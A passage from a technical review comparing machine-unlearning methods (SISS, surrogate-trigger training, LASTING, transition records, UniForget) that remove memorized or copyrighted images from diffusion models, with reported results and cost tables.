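In theory, $\lambda$ doesn't affect the average loss, but in practice it matters a lot. With $\lambda=0$, every noisy picture comes from $x$. Unless the noise is heavy, such a picture looks nothing like $a$, so $w_a$ is almost always close to zero and SISS behaves like naive deletion. With $\lambda=1$, the removal term dominates and SISS ruins the model, as gradient ascent does. Alberti and colleagues suspect that the average loss stays the same only because of rare samples with extreme weights, and they use $\lambda=0.5$.

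The strength factor $s$ controls how strongly training removes the images in $A$, beyond what naive deletion does. The loss averages to $L_{X\setminus A}-s\,\tfrac{k}{n-k}L_A$, which at $s=0$ is the same as for naive deletion. During training, the program adjusts $s$ to keep the gradient of the removal term at about a tenth the size of the gradient that preserves the other images. Alberti and colleagues prove that with small enough training steps, a removal gradient of this size can't stop the loss on the kept images from falling. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't guarantee removal, so the evidence for removal has to come from experiments.

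### What SISS removed

On the celebrity faces, SISS lowered the similarity score from 0.87 to 0.36 with an FID of 25.1, slightly better than the unedited model's. Computing the two terms separately gave a similarity of 0.32 and an FID of 20.1, so using the same noisy picture for both saves computation but doesn't improve the result. EraseDiff, which trains the model to output unrelated random noise when given the unwanted image, reached a lower similarity of 0.19, but its FID rose to 117.8.

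In a smaller experiment, Alberti and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with a single picture of a T-shirt mixed in at a rate of 1%. The model drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of samples. After 300 steps of naive deletion, that fell to 0.04%, and after 300 steps of SISS, the T-shirt appeared in none of 30,720 samples. Retraining from scratch took 117,500 steps.

SISS also made the T-shirt less likely than retraining did. On a scale where higher means less likely, the T-shirt scored 1.00 in the original model, 6.17 in the retrained one and 8.09 after SISS. Data-point unlearning aims to match the retrained model, so SISS seems to have overshot, although Alberti and colleagues count the lower likelihood as an improvement. An unnaturally low likelihood might also help someone work out which picture the developer removed.

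SISS is hard to apply to Stable Diffusion because it needs images to keep as well as one to remove, and a memorized caption normally comes with a single training image. Alberti and colleagues generated 128 images from each caption and used a clustering program to separate the copies from the rest. Many captions produced only copies, so the researchers first edited those captions by hand until they produced other images too. For "Mothers influence on her young hippo", adding two apostrophes was enough.

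Alberti and colleagues tested 45 prompts and counted a removal as successful if none of 16 new images was a copy and image quality stayed above a minimum throughout training. SISS succeeded on nearly 90% of the prompts, and its removals carried over to the original captions better than those of naive deletion or EraseDiff. The researchers note that the hand editing is hard to automate and warn that SISS may not satisfy copyright law, since it trains on the protected picture.

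Kowalczuk and colleagues later tested SISS with their 50-step search for text embeddings. They tried to remove each of 112 verbatim images from a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 35 updates per image, and could still reproduce 39% of them. That figure includes nine images on which they never ran SISS, because they found no edited caption that produced both copies and other pictures. Without those nine, the rate is about 34%. This is far better than the results for ESD or Wanda, but removing one image per model is easier than removing all of them from a single model, which is what a developer needs.

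### Surrogate images and many triggers

SISS trains with only one prompt per image, but a memorized image has many triggers. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk and colleagues propose searching for new triggers during training and teaching the model to draw something else in response to each.

The replacements are surrogate images, which resemble the memorized picture in content and style but don't copy it. Kowalczuk and colleagues make them by switching off the neurons that NeMo selects and prompting the model with the original caption. This doesn't delete the memorized image, but it stops the caption from reproducing it while the model generates varied substitutes. The method therefore avoids the search for anchor prompts that slowed Concept Ablation.

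In each epoch, the program does the following for every memorized image:

1. It searches for a text embedding $y$ that makes the current model reproduce the image. The search takes 50 steps and starts from the caption in odd-numbered epochs and from random numbers in even-numbered ones.
2. It adds noise to a surrogate and trains the model to predict that noise when given $y$.
3. It also trains the model on an ordinary image from LAION with its own caption, to preserve its other abilities.
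4. It repeats the two training steps twice more with the same $y$ and new pictures.

The loss for each update is

$$L=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde z_t,y,t)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},c',t')\rVert_2^2$$

where $\tilde z_t$ is the noisy surrogate and $z'_{t'}$ is the noisy ordinary image with caption $c'$. Each trigger now comes with several pictures, so the best noise prediction at the noisiest steps points towards their average and no longer towards any single image.

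Training updates all the U-Net's weights. After five epochs, the search could reproduce only 2% of the 112 images, and the original captions produced no copies at all. FID on everyday captions improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search could reproduce 6% of the 32 listed images, and FID worsened from 15.21 to 16.01.

The method also worked on 388 template cases in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Kowalczuk and colleagues compared only the foregrounds, the search recovered 7% of them, the same rate as for images the model had never memorized.

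Both parts of the loss are necessary. Training without the surrogates amounts to naive deletion. When the ordinary images were left out, the model stopped copying, but FID rose to 31.0 after five epochs and to above 80 after 40.

The 2% figure comes from a test that closely resembles the training, since both use the same 50-step search. Kowalczuk and colleagues also varied the search, with these results after five epochs:

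| Search used in the test | Images recovered after training on 50-step triggers | Images recovered after training on 100-step triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps from the caption | 2% | 1% |
| 50 steps from a random start | 4% | 2% |
| 100 steps from a random start | 29% | 5% |

Doubling the length of the search brought back 29% of the images. Some of these may be false positives, but a 100-step search from captions reproduced only 8% of ordinary photographs, so many of the 29% probably remained easier to reproduce than ordinary images. Training on stronger triggers mostly prevented this, at least against a search of the same strength. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an existing attack that searches for typed prompts. It failed, but it had also failed against the pruned models.

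The effect on other images is worse than FID suggests. On a benchmark of how accurately images follow detailed prompts, the texture score fell from 0.43 to 0.37 and the spatial relations score from 0.12 to 0.09. NeMo lowered both scores less. Further training on 80,000 ordinary images recovered some of the loss and left the memorization rate at 3%, so memorized images don't seem to return as easily under harmless training as concepts removed with ESD do.

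The repair takes about 70 seconds per image on one A100 processor, or a little over two hours for all 112. Its main limitation is that the developer must already know which images the model has memorized and have a copy of each one and its caption.

### When deletions follow one another

A later removal can undo or damage an earlier one, as with concepts. Two papers from September 2026 measure how often this happens with single images.

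Kim and colleagues removed 300 celebrity faces one at a time from the same model. They counted a face as removed if its SSCD score was below 0.7, and as reappeared if its score was below 0.7 right after its removal but not at the end of the sequence. They did not retrain the model on removed faces during the sequence. They also removed 30 memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows four of the six methods they compared, including ReTrack, a 2026 method that steers the model from the unwanted image towards similar images in the remaining data.

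| Method | Faces removed at the end | Faces that reappeared | Stable Diffusion images removed at the end | Stable Diffusion images that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 91.7% | 7.9% | 66.7% | 22.4% |
| EraseDiff | 45.4% | 53.9% | 61.7% | 31.3% |
| ReTrack | 43.1% | 49.8% | 93.3% | 6.9% |
| LASTING | 96.8% | 3.1% | 88.3% | 5.9% |

About half of the faces removed with EraseDiff or ReTrack came back. ReTrack did much better on Stable Diffusion, where it kept more images removed than LASTING, the method Kim and colleagues propose.

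To find out which images were likely to return, they looked at slightly altered versions of each removed photograph. Even if the model no longer reconstructs the photograph itself, it may still remove noise easily from a picture that differs by a tiny amount per pixel. They measured this with

$$R=\frac{L(a)-L(a+\delta)}{L(a)}$$

where $L(a)$ is the denoising loss on the removed image $a$, and $\delta$ is the small change that a search finds lowers the loss most. If the loss is 0.10 on the photograph and 0.07 on its easiest neighbour, $R$ is 0.3. Images with a higher $R$ straight after removal were more likely to reappear within the next 30 deletions. The link is moderate. Given one image that came back and one that didn't, $R$ was higher for the one that came back in 67% to 75% of cases, depending on the method.

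LASTING uses this finding to modify SISS. Before each update, it takes eight search steps to find the neighbour that is easiest to denoise, then uses that neighbour instead of the photograph in SISS's removal term. In a sequence of 200 faces, 2.5% reappeared with LASTING and 5.5% with plain SISS. The share rose to 23.7% when the neighbour was random and 37.2% when it was the hardest one to denoise.

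Because of the search, LASTING takes 960 seconds per face, compared with 258 for SISS. To match the computation approximately, Kim and colleagues gave SISS extra steps. The faces then looked more thoroughly forgotten straight after removal, with an average similarity of 0.07 instead of 0.28 over the 300 faces. By the end, however, 31.0% had reappeared, compared with 9.7% for ordinary SISS and 2.3% for LASTING in the same single run. Removing an image more forcefully doesn't make the removal last, perhaps because larger updates also disturb earlier removals more.

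Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, protect earlier removals by keeping a record of what each one changed. While they still have the unwanted image, they make several noisy versions of it and save the model's responses before and after the removal, $y^-$ and $y^+$. The difference $d=y^+-y^-$ is the direction in which the removal moved the response. During later removals, they check the current response $y$ to the same noisy picture:

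$$m=\frac{(y-y^+)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert_2},\qquad \text{penalty}=\max(0,-m)^2$$

Suppose a removal moved one number in the response from 0.2 to 0.8. If a later update brings it down to 0.7, then $m=-0.1$ and the penalty is 0.01. If it rises to 0.9, the penalty is zero because the response has moved further from its original value. The rule also ignores changes at right angles to $d$, which leaves the model freer to adapt than a rule that freezes its responses would.

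The memory stays small however many removal requests arrive, because the program keeps only the newest record and a fixed number of older ones. It chooses older records that respond to different kinds of weight change. Most of the Stable Diffusion tests used two older records, and the removal method was ReTrack.

Jeong and colleagues removed 48 memorized images in succession from Stable Diffusion 1.4, in three different orders. By Alberti and colleagues' standard, 98.6% of removals with their method were successful at the end, compared with 91.7% for ReTrack alone and 87.5% for SISS. Gradient ascent scored zero because its images failed the quality requirement. The success rate was 92.4% when Jeong and colleagues penalized every change in the response instead of only reversals, and 93.1% when they kept only the most recent records. These gaps are small in absolute terms, since one image in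 one order counts for 0.7 points.

The records contain noisy versions of the deleted pictures. Jeong and colleagues discard the originals after each request, but a picture with little noise added can still be recognizable, so deleting only the originals may not satisfy someone who wants every copy destroyed.

The two September papers report different results for SISS. After 50 faces had been removed, its average similarity score was 0.47 in Kim and colleagues' tests and 0.68 in Jeong and colleagues' tests. The difference is reversed on Stable Diffusion, where SISS succeeded on 66.7% of 30 images in one paper and 87.5% of 48 in the other. The papers used different images and training settings. Even within Kim and colleagues' paper, the reappearance rate for SISS ranged from 5.5% to 20.5% depending on which 200 faces they removed. Neither paper tests the other's new method, so it is unclear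 which works better.

### Pruning without a list of images

All of these methods need the unwanted image, but in *Unconsciously Forget* (December 2025), Jin and colleagues try to reduce memorization without knowing what the model has memorized. They assume that copyrighted content comes from a small part of the network that the model doesn't need for ordinary pictures.

Their method, UniForget, prunes FLUX using 256 neutral prompts, which GPT-4o helped them choose. It learns a mask $M$ that switches off parts of the attention, feed-forward and normalization layers by minimizing

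$$\frac1N\lVert F(c)-F_M(c)\rVert_2^2+\beta\times(\text{share of parts left on})$$

$F(c)$ is the finished latent that the original model generates for a neutral prompt $c$, $F_M(c)$ is the pruned model's, and $N$ is the number of values in each. The squared difference penalizes changes to ordinary pictures, while the other term rewards switching off parts of the model. A larger $\beta$ leads to more pruning.

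At the medium setting, GPT-4o detected copyrighted content in 10.2% of images generated from requests for comic-book characters, compared with 42.6% for the unedited FLUX.1 schnell. For celebrities, the rate fell from 43.2% to 17.4%. FID rose only slightly, from 32.0 to 32.4. The strongest setting reduced the celebrity rate to 5.3% but raised FID to 38.9. LLaVA, another vision-language model, still detected copyrighted content in 41.5% of the comic-book images at the medium setting, compared with GPT-4o's 10.2%.

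These tests cover only concepts, so they don't show whether UniForget stops FLUX from copying a particular training image. The method relies on the same kind of assumption as NeMo and Wanda, so it too would need testing with a search for other text embeddings. Removing duplicate images before training also needs no list. It greatly reduces the number of exact copies a model learns to make, but it can't repair an existing model.

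### Comparing the methods

The costs below come from different models and processors, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | What the developer needs | Cost | Effect on other images | Most demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | The image, pictures to keep and, for Stable Diffusion, an edited caption | 258 seconds per face | FID on faces from 30.3 to 25.1 | Search for embeddings recovered 39% |
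| Surrogates and many triggers | The image, its caption and ordinary captioned images | About 70 seconds per image | Everyday FID from 14.44 to 13.61, but prompts followed less accurately | The same search recovered 2%, and a longer one 29% |
| LASTING | The same as SISS | 960 seconds per face | FID of 23.1 after 300 faces, compared with 21.8 for SISS | 3.1% reappeared over 300 deletions |
| Transition records | The image, pictures to keep and records of a few past deletions | At most one extra correction per training step | FID of 25.5 after 50 faces, compared with 31.5 for ReTrack | 98.6% success after 48 deletions |
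| UniForget | 256 neutral prompts | One training run for the mask | Everyday FID from 32.0 to 32.4 at the medium setting | Fewer characters and celebrities detected, with no test for copied images |

For a developer who has a list of memorized images and plans to publish the weights, surrogates with many triggers have the best evidence, because they are the only method here that held up well against a search for other text embeddings. However, Kowalczuk and colleagues removed all the images together and didn't test the effect of later removal requests. The two September papers show that removals can survive dozens or hundreds of later removals, but they include no search for other text embeddings, so the images may still be about as easy to recover as they were after SISS.
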